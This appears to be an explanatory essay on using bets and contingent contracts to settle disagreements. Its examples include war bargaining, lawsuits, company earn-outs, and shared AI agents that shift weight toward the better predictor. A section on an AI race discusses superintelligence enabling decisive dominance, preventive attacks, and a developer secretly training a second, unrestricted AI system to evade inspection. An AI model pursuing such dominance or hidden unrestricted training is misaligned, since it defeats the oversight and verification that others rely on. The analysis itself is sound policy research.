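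Many small bets are easier to enforce than one large one, because the loser of each bet has less to gain by refusing to pay, and refusing would also end the later bets. Suppose the prize is a yearly income, and A and B bet on the price of wheat every year, with the winner getting 90% of that year's income. Fighting is always worth 60% of all the income still to come, including the current year's. A loser that pays gives up half a year's income, because it keeps 10% of this year's income instead of 60%, but it expects 62% instead of 60% in every later year. It will pay only if it expects at least 25 more years of such bets and cares about them as much as about the present.

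A bet on which each side is 70% sure of winning, with the whole year's income at stake, would do better. The loser would give up 60% of a year's income and expect to gain 10% in each later year, so six more years would make up the loss. But there must be no fixed last year, because the loser in that year would have no reason to pay. The loser in the year before would then have none either, and so on back to the start. The parties may also learn from repeated bets which of them forecasts wheat prices better. Their expected gains would then shrink, even if they still disagreed about the war.

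### A race for advanced AI

A race to build advanced AI could create an extreme case of shifting power. The first country to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to invent decisive weapons, disable its rivals' nuclear forces or outgrow the rest of the world's economy. It might sincerely promise in a treaty to share the benefits, but once it had superintelligence, other countries could no longer punish it for breaking that promise. Its rivals may therefore have a reason to attack before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make essentially this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Writers on AI often call such an attack pre-emptive, but in Powell's terms it would be a preventive war.

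Suppose A and B are evenly matched and would split 100 points equally, but A is about to build superintelligence. If A gains complete dominance, it can take everything. B expects 40 points from a war now. If B assigns probability *q* to A gaining dominance and taking everything, B expects (1 − *q*) × 50 points from waiting. B does better by attacking if *q* is above 20%.

This depends heavily on how much B would lose by fighting. If B would lose 45 points instead of 10, as it might in a nuclear war, an attack would be worth only 5 points, and *q* would have to be above 90%. It also assumes that an attack would stop A's project for good and that superintelligence would bring complete dominance. If B could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after A succeeded, A would have a reason to leave B a share.

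A and B may well disagree about who will win the race, but betting on it would not help. If the winner owed the payment, the loser would receive it only if the winner chose to pay. If the loser owed it, the winner could take it even without a bet.

Satellites can show the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run in them, so countries may misjudge how far ahead or behind they are. More openness, such as allowing inspections, could correct these mistakes, but a country that learned its rival was close to success might attack sooner.

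Countries could also negotiate over the shift in power itself. For example, A could accept a limit on its computing power that B could check, much as a state might give up a weapons programme or withdraw troops from a border. Better lie detection might show whether A's leaders meant to keep their word, although it could not bind their successors. A could train its AI to refuse to help A overpower other countries, perhaps in a program that B could inspect. B would still need to know that A had not secretly trained a second system without that restriction.

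## Evidence from lawsuits, company sales and experiments

Most evidence on contingent contracts comes from lawsuits, company sales and laboratory games, because governments seldom publish the wagers they considered. Litigants and companies usually have a court that can make the loser pay. Their experience is therefore better evidence of whether people agree to such contracts, and what happens when they do, than of whether hostile states would keep them.

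### Optimism in a simulated lawsuit

A lawsuit resembles the dispute between A and B, since a trial is costly but two optimists may still prefer it to any settlement.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) describe a bargaining game that they and their colleagues used in several experiments. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student plays the plaintiff and another the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of case material. Each guesses how much a judge who read the same pages awarded the plaintiff, and earns a reward for a close guess. The two then have 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without an agreement costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agree, the defendant pays the judge's award of $30,560.

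In the earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. The students had no private information and were assigned roles at random, so different priors cannot explain why plaintiffs as a group guessed higher. Psychologists call this *self-serving bias*, a tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour.

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether the bias causes disputes by varying when students learned their roles. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,600 in the first group and $6,900 in the second. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements among pairs who learned their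 roles early, but the effect was substantially smaller.

Babcock and colleagues then looked for a way to reduce the bias. They paired up 98 business students and asked those in 23 of the 49 pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
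| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Simply telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were not.

Wrong forecasts were probably not the only obstacle. In the ten pairs that failed to settle, the guesses were $41,800 apart on average, but each pair lost at least $50,000 in fees by holding out to the end. So, on average, there was initially a settlement that both sides should have preferred to holding out. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also blame biased judgements of what is fair, and report such a bias in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Although a wager can satisfy two sides with different forecasts, it may not satisfy someone who thinks that paying anything would be unjust.

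Lawyers might judge a case more calmly than the people involved in it. Spamann (2024) cautions that the students in these experiments played the parties themselves, and that acting as an advocate may have different psychological effects. But Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier studies found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers and law students who represented a client.

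### Agreements that limit the verdict

In 2004 a truck hit the back of Delbert Sanders's pickup. The truck driver and his insurer admitted liability but disputed how badly Sanders had hurt his back. Sanders demanded $1.3 million and they offered $500,000. Before the verdict, the two sides signed a *high-low agreement* that guaranteed Sanders at least $300,000 and limited the payment to $1.5 million. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, so he received $1.5 million.

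*Trial and Settlement* (Prescott, Spier and Yoon, 2014) uses this case to introduce its study of high-low agreements. A trial between two optimists is already a bet, and a high-low agreement makes the bet smaller. If both sides are confident but at least one dislikes risk, they may prefer such an agreement to a settlement or an ordinary trial.

Prescott and colleagues searched the files of a large US insurer for disputed claims that closed between January 2004 and March 2009. Among about 46,000 disputes, they found 935 in which the parties discussed or signed a high-low agreement. The 246 signed agreements had an average minimum of about $44,000 and an average maximum of about $161,000. In 147 of these cases the parties later settled, sometimes with the help of a mediator. The other 99 went to trial or arbitration. The plaintiff received the minimum in 15% of those cases, the maximum in another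 15%, and something in between in 68%.

The researchers also estimated how much each case would cost to fight, and used changes in the amount the insurer set aside for the claim to estimate how unpredictable its result was. The odds that the parties would discuss or sign a high-low agreement, rather than go to trial without one, were five to nine times higher in cheap, unpredictable cases than in expensive, predictable ones. Most of the difference came from unpredictability. These results are consistent with people using the agreements to reduce risk, but Prescott and colleagues could not observe the litigants' beliefs or attitudes to risk, and they do not claim to have shown why people sign.

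A smaller range of possible awards also gives each side less reason to spend money on winning. In one model, each side's spending is proportional to the square of the difference between the high and the low award, so halving that difference cuts spending to a quarter.

Optimists who don't mind risk would rather raise the stakes, for instance by agreeing to double any award. Prescott and colleagues note that laws against gambling might prevent this, although ancient Hindu law taxed bets on lawsuits to raise money for the judiciary. Courts usually enforce high-low agreements, but most jurisdictions restrict them in some way, according to the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements*. One plaintiffs' lawyer complained that the agreements reduce a trial to a wager.

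### How a bet on the verdict can cause a trial

A high-low agreement makes a trial less risky for the litigants, but this can make them less willing to avoid one. Spier and Prescott (2018), in *Contracting on Litigation*, study this effect in a model where a plaintiff and a defendant disagree about the average award, dislike risk and know each other's beliefs. As evidence that litigants disagree in this way, they cite a study in which experienced trial lawyers were as overconfident as beginners and did not become less so as the trial approached.

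In their numerical example, the plaintiff expects an award of $90,000 and the defendant expects one of $50,000. Each is uncertain about the award, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and is risk-averse enough to pay $20,000 to remove this uncertainty. A trial also costs each side $4,000.

If the only alternative to settling is an ordinary trial, the plaintiff will accept at least 90 − 20 − 4 = 66 thousand dollars, and the defendant will pay up to 50 + 20 + 4 = 74 thousand. They can settle for any amount between the two.

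Suppose they can also agree that, after a trial, the defendant will pay a fixed $35,000 plus half of whatever the court awards. Halving the stakes cuts each side's cost of risk to a quarter of what it was, or $5,000.

| | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the defendant will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | $66,000 | $74,000 |
| Trial with the contract | $71,000 | $69,000 |

With the contract available, no settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial. In general, let *d* be the difference between the two sides' estimates of the average award, *r* the total they would pay to avoid the risk of an ordinary trial, and *k* their combined legal costs. Under Spier and Prescott's assumptions, the two sides go to trial without a contract if

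*k* < *d* − *r*,

and with the best possible contract if

*k* < *d*² / (4*r*).

The second limit is never lower than the first. In the example, *d* and *r* are both $40,000, so the first limit is zero and the second is $10,000. The parties' combined costs of $8,000 lie between these limits.

By their own beliefs, the litigants together gain $2,000 by going to trial instead of settling. But if they shared the same belief about the average award, whatever it was, they would together lose $18,000, with $8,000 going to legal costs and $10,000 coming from the added risk. Spier and Prescott find that outside investors can increase the number of trials by buying a share of a claim or insuring a defendant against losing. If such investors expected an award of $80,000 in this example, the combined legal costs at which a trial is still worthwhile to the litigants would rise from at most $10,000 to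 at most $12,500.

The contract causes a trial because it pays out only if there is one, just as A and B's bet on who would win their war pays out only if they fight. A wager that could replace a trial would have to be on a proxy event.

A shorter trial is a partial substitute. New York has a programme of summary jury trials, which are simpler and quicker than ordinary ones. Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, examined more than 2,700 cases from this programme and found high-low agreements in about 80% of them. The cases with an agreement were 11% less likely to settle afterwards. Prescott and Spier point out that this doesn't prove the agreements prevented settlements, since people who are unlikely to settle have more use for such an agreement.

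When a short trial with a high-low agreement replaces a full trial, it is much like the limited contest that A and B might hold instead of a war. It is an additional fight if the litigants would otherwise have settled.

### Earn-outs in company sales

When the buyer and seller of a company disagree about how well it will do, they can use an earn-out, which ties part of the price to later results.

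Suppose a company will be worth $100 million if its new product succeeds and $60 million if it fails. The owner thinks the chance of success is 75%, so she values the company at $90 million and won't sell for less. The buyer thinks the chance is 25%, but he can run the company more efficiently and add $5 million to its value in either case. He values it at $75 million, so no fixed price suits both. But they can agree on $62 million now and another $40 million if the product succeeds. The owner then expects to receive $92 million, while the buyer expects to pay $72 million for a company he values at $75 million.

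This contract allows a sale that would not otherwise take place. Unlike a bet on a verdict, it does not require the two sides to fight, because the product will succeed or fail anyway.

According to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026), 24% of private-company sales outside the life sciences included an earn-out in 2025, compared with 17% from 2014 to 2022. In biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, 78% of sales in 2025 included one, often as payments for reaching a milestone. The share outside the life sciences had peaked at 33% in 2023, and Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) links the peak to the disruption that followed the pandemic.

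Private equity and venture capital funds made $51.32 billion of sales with earn-outs in the first ten months of 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018 (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025). That figure is the total value of the deals, only part of which depended on later results.

Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum earn-out. SRS Acquiom examined 100 sales with earn-outs that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, again outside the life sciences. Buyers had made earn-out payments in 59% of these sales, but had paid only 21% of the total they might have owed. In the life sciences, companies had reached 22% of the milestones that were due.

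These figures suggest that many sellers were too optimistic, but they don't prove it. A seller may agree to an ambitious target without expecting to meet it, and treat any payment for meeting it as a bonus. The buyer also controls the company after the sale, and may run it so that results stay below the target.

In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq*, a dispute over a payment that depended on a company's revenue after its sale. Qinetiq had bought the technology company Cyveillance for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if Cyveillance's revenue grew enough. The contract forbade Qinetiq to divert or defer revenue with the intention of reducing that payment. Revenue fell short of the target, so the sellers received nothing extra, and they sued. They argued that Qinetiq had broken the contract if it knew that its decisions would reduce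 the payment. The court held that Qinetiq would have had to act at least partly in order to reduce it, which the sellers had not shown.

The parties had settled their disagreement about the company's future but then disagreed about who was responsible for the result. BRG's *M&A Disputes Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists earn-outs among the features of company sales that raise the risk of conflict.

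A market price is harder for one side to influence than the revenue of a company it controls. Prescott and colleagues describe the bank First Union's 1994 bid to buy BancFlorida with its own shares. BancFlorida's shareholders would get 0.669 of a First Union share for each share they held, as long as First Union's price stayed between $41.875 and $44.875. Below that range they would get First Union shares worth $28, and above it shares worth $30. Both sides could therefore bet on First Union's price, but the bet could change the payment by at most $2 per BancFlorida share.

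### When negotiators think of a bet

Two sides may not think of a bet even when their disagreement would let them both gain from one. In *It's a Bet!*, Laura Kray, Leigh Thompson and Allan Lind test when negotiators find such agreements. They expected a problem-solving approach to help, but thought negotiators who gave too much weight to one consideration and too little to another would be less likely to take it.

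In two experiments, the researchers varied the negotiators' relationship with each other and the pressure on them to account for the result. In the first, both sides could gain by fitting their interests together, and the researchers recorded whether they made a contingent agreement. The second used a written scenario. Both experiments supported the prediction, so how negotiators approach their disagreement matters as well as its size.

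An offer to bet can also test whether someone is bluffing. Harvard's Program on Negotiation gives the example of a town whose heating oil supplier promises stable prices. The town asks the supplier to guarantee that the price will rise by no more than 10% a year. If the promise was honest, the supplier should accept, perhaps after bargaining over the terms. If the supplier refuses, the town has a reason to doubt the promise, although an honest supplier may also refuse because it can't bear the risk.

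If B boasted about a new missile, A could use the same test by offering to bet on a public demonstration of it. But B might turn down the bet to protect a military secret, so A would learn less from a refusal than the town does.

### Laboratory tests of the causes of war

Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit, are hard to separate in historical cases because both are often present. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Kai Quek tested them in a laboratory game of crisis bargaining. Quek reports that the inability to commit sharply increased how often players fought, and that private information made no significant difference when power was shifting between the players.

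Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a similar situation, in which one player is growing stronger and the other can start a preventive war. When fighting was expensive, there were almost no such wars if the rising player made a large enough offer in the first stage. This offer resembles the immediate payment A might make to persuade B not to attack before A grows stronger.

These results support Powell's emphasis on commitment. They don't show that private information is harmless when power is stable, and players with small sums at stake may behave differently from governments. Neither experiment tested whether people with different priors would accept a bet instead of fighting.

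### Disputes without a court

Besides collecting payments, a court produces the verdict on which litigants bet, enforces any limit on the award, and stops the loser from starting the dispute again. A and B would have to arrange all of this themselves.

Each government could list its own weaknesses without trusting the other or signing anything, for example by asking some of its officers to argue the other side's case. In the experiment, this kind of exercise reduced the average gap between the two sides' guesses by almost four-fifths. A similar reduction would lower A's and B's estimates of their own chances from 70% each to about 54%, and both would then prefer an equal split to war. But the exercise can only be expected to work this well if their optimism comes from bias. If they have different priors and have already considered the evidence carefully, each may list its weaknesses and still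 put its chance of winning at 70%.

A limit on what the winner can take is less useful to two sides considering war. If they agreed that the loser would keep at least 20 of the 100 points, a victorious army could still take everything. If both sides trusted the limit, it might even encourage war, because risk-averse sides may settle out of fear of total defeat.

An earn-out is closer to what A and B need, but the seller hands over the company before receiving the last payment and relies on a court to collect it. If A gave up territory in return for a payment that depended on later events, A would need a deposit or a guarantor instead of a court.

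In *Betting on the Future* (1999), Max Bazerman and James Gillespie say that parties to a contingent contract must continue to deal with each other, be able to enforce the contract, and be able to measure the outcome openly. Neighbouring states meet the first condition because they have to keep dealing with each other, and they can meet the third by choosing an event that both can observe. To meet the second, they still have to make the loser prefer paying to fighting.

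## Joint policies that favour the better predictor

A wager between A and B works only if the loser pays. If a shared agent, such as a company, a robot or an AI system, controls the prize, they can write the wager into its instructions. The agent then settles the bet itself by doing more for the winner.

*Servant of Many Masters* suggests that people might share agents such as a family's household robots, an office team's software assistant, or a security system that serves several countries. The owners want different things, so they must agree on how much the agent should do for each of them. If they can't, they may build competing agents instead.

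### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The standard approach to choosing a joint policy comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the parties agree on all the probabilities and each maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much someone values an outcome. A Pareto optimal policy then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, so the parties only have to bargain over the weights.

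According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers often appeal to this theorem to argue that an AI system with several users should combine their preferences. But the theorem depends on shared beliefs. The AI researcher Andrew Critch told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2020 that this is a key assumption that the theorem does not state explicitly.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a planner who must respect every preference that all the individuals share, where the individuals may be unable to rank some options. If their interests are diverse enough, the planner can give weight to all of them only if there is a prior that everyone considers among the most plausible. Without such a prior, even slight differences in belief can force the planner to follow one person alone.

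### A cake of unknown colour

Critch (2017) uses an example about dividing a cake to show why fixed weights are not enough, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. A robot will divide the cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Each knows what the other believes.

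An even split is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

No fixed weights can produce it, because the resulting scores don't depend on the colour. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − *r*).

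| Alice's weight | What the robot does with either colour | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But one of them is always a split, so either Alice or Bob would still expect at most 20.

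The gain comes entirely from the disagreement. If both thought the colours equally likely, each would value the bet at 15 and prefer to split the cake. Each prefers the bet only if they think their chance of winning is more than two-thirds.

### Critch's theorem

Critch's theorem describes every Pareto optimal policy for an agent that makes a series of decisions for two parties with different beliefs. At each step, the agent must choose the action that maximises

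*w*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>1</sub> × *E*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub> × *E*<sub>2</sub>.

The starting weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> stay the same. *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given what the agent did. *E*<sub>1</sub> is the utility that party 1 would now expect from the action. *P*<sub>2</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are the same quantities for party 2.

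The agent therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the party that predicted the observations better. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice had given this a probability of 90% and Bob 10%, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

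The proof has three steps. First, the parties can mix any two policies by tossing a coin at the start to decide which one the agent follows. Plotting each policy by the two parties' expected utilities therefore gives a convex region. Any point on its Pareto optimal edge maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities for some pair of weights.

The second step is to imagine a single agent in a world that depends on a coin flip the agent can't see. With probability *w*<sub>1</sub>, the world follows party 1's beliefs and only party 1's utility counts, and with probability *w*<sub>2</sub>, the same is true of party 2. The agent's expected utility equals the weighted sum from the first step, so a policy that is Pareto optimal for the two parties is also the best policy for this agent.

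Third, such an agent would use its observations to work out how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds between the two sides by the ratio of the probabilities that the two parties' beliefs gave to each observation. The probabilities it gives to the two sides are the shifting weights in the theorem. If the parties have the same beliefs, the agent learns nothing about the coin from its observations, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's result follows.

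The coin links a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose wishes matter, although evidence for the first is not normally evidence for the second. Critch calls the coin a fiction, but suggests that a person who acted on such a mixture of outlooks might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

The agent settles bets on everything it observes, including trivia. A party that predicted the noise in the robot's camera better would gain weight in the agent's decisions, even if the noise had nothing to do with the robot's work.

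Different discount rates, like different beliefs, are a reason to move away from fixed weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) finds that if the parties discount the future at different rates, the shared agent's rewards must depend on past events as well as the current situation.

### A robot on ice

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule in a simulation of a robot crossing a grid. The first party wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is icy, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the robot to the wrong square.

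In the first run, every move succeeded. The robot headed for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. Each success is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely on the first party's beliefs as on the other's, so eight in a row multiply the first party's odds by about six.

In the second run, the ground was icy and the robot slipped on its first move. The first party had given a slip zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. The robot went to goal 2. If the first party had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, its odds would have fallen to a twentieth of their starting value. Allowing that chance would have made little difference in the first run, where eight successes would still have multiplied its odds by 5.5.

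Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the robot's route to estimate how the losing party would view its prospects. In the first run, the second party would have remained hopeful until the robot turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. In the second run, the first party would have lost hope after one move. The experiment shows that an agent can carry out the rule in a small world, but not that people would accept it. A reviewer for the NIPS 2018 conference asked for more experiments.

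### Weights that move like a bettor's money

The weights change in the same way as the wealth of people who follow the *Kelly criterion*, a rule John L. Kelly introduced in 1956 for choosing how much to bet. Suppose a contract costs *m* euros and pays 1 euro if an event happens. If someone thinks the event has a probability *p* higher than *m*, the rule is to spend the fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on these contracts. In the long run, someone who follows the rule will almost certainly become richer than an otherwise identical person who doesn't. For a single bet, the rule is best for someone who values an extra euro half as much when they have twice as much money.

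Anna and Ben, who put each new restaurant's chance of survival at 60% and 40%, were making Kelly bets every year. Their even odds correspond to a price of 50 cents for a contract that pays 1 euro, so Anna staked (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20% of her 100 euros on survival, and Ben staked the same amount on closure. If the first restaurant survived, Anna had 120 of their 200 euros, or 60%. A shared agent that started with equal weights on their beliefs would also give Anna's a weight of 60% after seeing the restaurant survive.

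*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that this match holds for any number of Kelly bettors. The market price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their wealth. After each event, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave the outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. The market also predicts almost as well as its best bettor. If two bettors start with equal wealth, the market gives any series of outcomes at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it.

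More cautious bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. If Anna and Ben staked half as much, Anna would have 110 euros after the first survival, or 55% of the total. Wealth shifts more slowly than it would under Bayes' rule, so cautious betting no longer matches Critch's theorem. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that these bettors act as if their probability lay between their own estimate and the market's. At the extreme, someone who thinks the price already reflects all the evidence stakes nothing, as in the no-trade theorems.

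A party's weight can also differ from its share of a prize. Alice had a weight of 90% but received the whole cake. The two are equal if each party has nothing else and values an extra point half as much when it has twice as many. In that case, if A and B started with equal weights and used the weapons test as their bet, the winner would get 83 of the 100 points and the loser 17. If they were risk-neutral, the winner would get all 100.

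### Would a selfish party accept these bets?

In the online post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski finds it odd that the parties make Kelly bets with their weight. Kelly bets suit someone whose utility is logarithmic in the stake, and *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the best reasons for using the rule all depend on such a preference. But a party's utility is rarely logarithmic in its weight. For example, Alice gets no more cake when her weight rises from 40% to 60%, but gets all of it when her weight rises from 60% to 70%.

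The weights in Critch's theorem move by the same simple formula in every case, whereas a selfish bettor would ignore bets that changed nothing and think hard about those at the tipping points. Demski concludes that the bets are altruistic, because the parties exchange weight to keep the policy Pareto optimal for the group rather than to benefit themselves.

A commenter on the post replied that selfishness is enough to explain the bets. Before they know the colour, Alice and Bob each value the bet at 27, so both would still prefer it if half a cake were worth 26 instead of 20, but both would prefer to split the cake if half were worth 28. The robot would also split the cake only if half were worth more than 27, because with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the whole cake to the better predictor scores 27.

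The commenter added that the weight a loser keeps reflects how badly the loser was willing to be treated in a case it thought unlikely. The weight is not a consolation prize, as leftover money would be.

The reply is convincing if the parties start from an agreement, such as the even split, that could be made better for both. But selfishness can't explain why they would move from one Pareto optimal policy to another, since any such move that helps one party hurts the other. It also can't explain why Bob would leave the robot alone once he knew the cake was red.

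### Starting weights and fallback options

A robot that always gives the whole cake to Alice is Pareto optimal too, but Bob would never agree to build it. Each party compares the joint policy with what it could get without an agreement, which for A and B is the fighting value.

If Alice and Bob could each get something worth 25 on their own, they would both reject an even split but accept the bet on the colour. Critch told Filan that this is why he cares about Pareto optimality. Nobody knows exactly how good the parties' alternatives are, so any improvement to the joint plan makes it more likely that both will accept it.

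If Alice's alternative were worth 28, the robot would have to favour her. It could give her the whole cake if it is red and, if it is green, toss a coin to decide between splitting it and giving it all to Bob. Alice would then expect 28 and Bob 22.5. This policy requires a starting weight of exactly 9/11 for Alice, at which splitting a green cake and giving it all to Bob score the same. Because the weights don't settle that choice, the parties would have to write the coin toss into the instructions. Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly to avoid such ties.

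### What the parties know about each other

The theorem assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob expects a green cake because he saw the baker buy green colouring, Alice should change her mind when she learns what he saw. If she doesn't know that he has such information, the robot will reward him for having private information rather than for having a better prior.

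Critch doubts that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people may finish an argument about whether a loss of privacy would distress the public without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". In his experience, longer discussion always reveals some confusion or difference in information. He also considers it a major shortcoming that the theory leaves out people and computers that change their beliefs by thinking, without any new observation.

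Critch proposes that the parties trade information for weight in the joint policy. Alice might accept a smaller weight if Bob told her what he knew, since she could then choose a better policy. He leaves open how they would decide how much weight to exchange for the information. If each party states its beliefs as a function of the other's, there may be several pairs of beliefs they could settle on.

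The shared agent may also know more than its owners, in which case *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* argues for trying to unify the parties' probabilities. Before Alice and Bob agree to bet, for instance, the robot could tell them what its camera usually sees.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes another way to combine beliefs when each person finds a range of priors plausible. To respect every agreement among members with the same interests, the group must form its own range from every combination of their priors. Alice and Bob would then pool their uncertainty instead of betting.

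Critch does not recommend using his rule as it stands. When Filan asked how the work could do harm, Critch said that someone might simply run the formula, though he thought this unlikely. Everyone might gladly agree to the plan because it looked good by their own beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs would then lose influence at every step. He describes this as a conflict between cooperation and fairness. The bets make people more willing to share an agent, but they also favour whoever was better informed at the start.

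### Reporting beliefs honestly

The agent must know what the parties believe to apply the rule, and they may have a reason to lie. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and asks Alice and Bob for their probabilities. Alice is 90% sure of red but reports 50%, while Bob honestly reports that he is 90% sure of green.

If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 5/6 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 36%, which is just enough for the robot to split the cake.

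| Reports | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 27 | 27 |
| Alice reports 50%, Bob is honest | 29 | 18 |
| Both report 50% | 20 | 20 |

Whatever the other does, Alice and Bob each gain 2 by reporting 50% instead of the truth. If both lie, their reports match and the robot splits the cake, so each ends up 7 worse off than if both had been honest.

Sprumont (2016) studies rules for two parties that never give either a reason to misreport their beliefs or values, and that never choose an outcome when another would be better for both. Under any such rule, in every state of the world, one of the two parties gets its favourite outcome, so the robot could never split the cake.

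*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) describes the rules under which no one gains by lying, for any number of parties. It requires only that a rule choose the plan everyone likes best when there is one. Some of these rules allow bets. For example, the robot could plan to give a green cake to Alice and a red one to Bob, and swap the colours only if both prefer it. Each expects 3 from the original plan and 27 after the swap. Neither gains by lying, because a lie could only cause a swap the liar doesn't want or block one they do want.

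Under this rule, Alice and Bob each expect the full 27 when they disagree, but the rule works badly when they agree. If both are 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob refuses to swap, so he expects 27 and Alice expects 3.

People may also fail to see that honesty is in their interest. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require honesty to be *obviously* best, meaning that the worst result of telling the truth is at least as good as the best result of lying. Among the rules that Bahel and Sprumont describe, only dictatorship passes this test. In the proof, Alice doesn't know what the others want, so in the states assigned to Bob, he may choose an outcome she hates if she tells the truth and happen to choose her favourite if she lies. The result covers rules that must work for all possible preferences, so it does not rule out the colour swap if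 everyone already knows that Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves.

### When the loser can leave

Once the robot in the simulation turned towards goal 1, the second party had little left to gain from it. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may want to end the cooperation. *Servant of Many Masters* likewise says that such contracts help only if the parties will uphold them after the bets are settled. It leaves for later work the case where the owners keep some control over the agent.

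Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, study much the same problem in an economic model where people with different beliefs share their uncertain incomes. If no one can withdraw from the arrangement, the best plans shift weight between them by Bayes' rule, as in Critch's theorem. Under mild assumptions, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose everything, as in the markets that Blume and Easley describe.

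Beker and Espino then let each person leave at any time and live on their own income for good, so the plan must be self-enforcing. With two people, the weights still follow Bayes' rule unless this would push someone's weight below the level at which they would leave, in which case it stops at that level.

Suppose A and B share an agent that starts by giving them equal weight, and B will leave if its weight falls below 25%. The agent observes something that was five times as likely under A's beliefs as under B's. Without the limit, A's weight would rise to 83%, but the agent stops raising it at 75% to keep B from leaving. The agent then observes something that was five times as likely under B's beliefs as under A's. The weights would now be equal again without the limit, but instead the ratio of A's weight to B's falls from 3:1 to 3:5. B ends up with 62.5% of the weight because A never received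 its full gain from the first observation.

In Beker and Espino's model, two people with fixed and different beliefs can therefore share the income forever, even if one of them is wrong. Neither ever loses everything, and the weights keep moving. This protection limits them to smaller bets. At the start, at least one of them would expect to do better if both could promise never to leave.

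## Bargaining between AI systems with different priors

If Alice and Bob each build a robot instead of sharing one, the robots may have to bargain over the cake and may fail to agree for the same reasons as A and B. But developers have some control over what their AI systems believe, and AI systems may be able to prove things about themselves that states cannot.

### Where an AI system's priors come from

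The beliefs of today's AI systems depend on their training data, training method and instructions, rather than on an explicit list of starting probabilities. Developers choose these differently, so two systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) calls the task of choosing compatible priors the *prior selection problem*. He argues that many priors may be reasonable for a system with limited computing power, and that systems from different developers will not have the same priors unless the developers coordinate.

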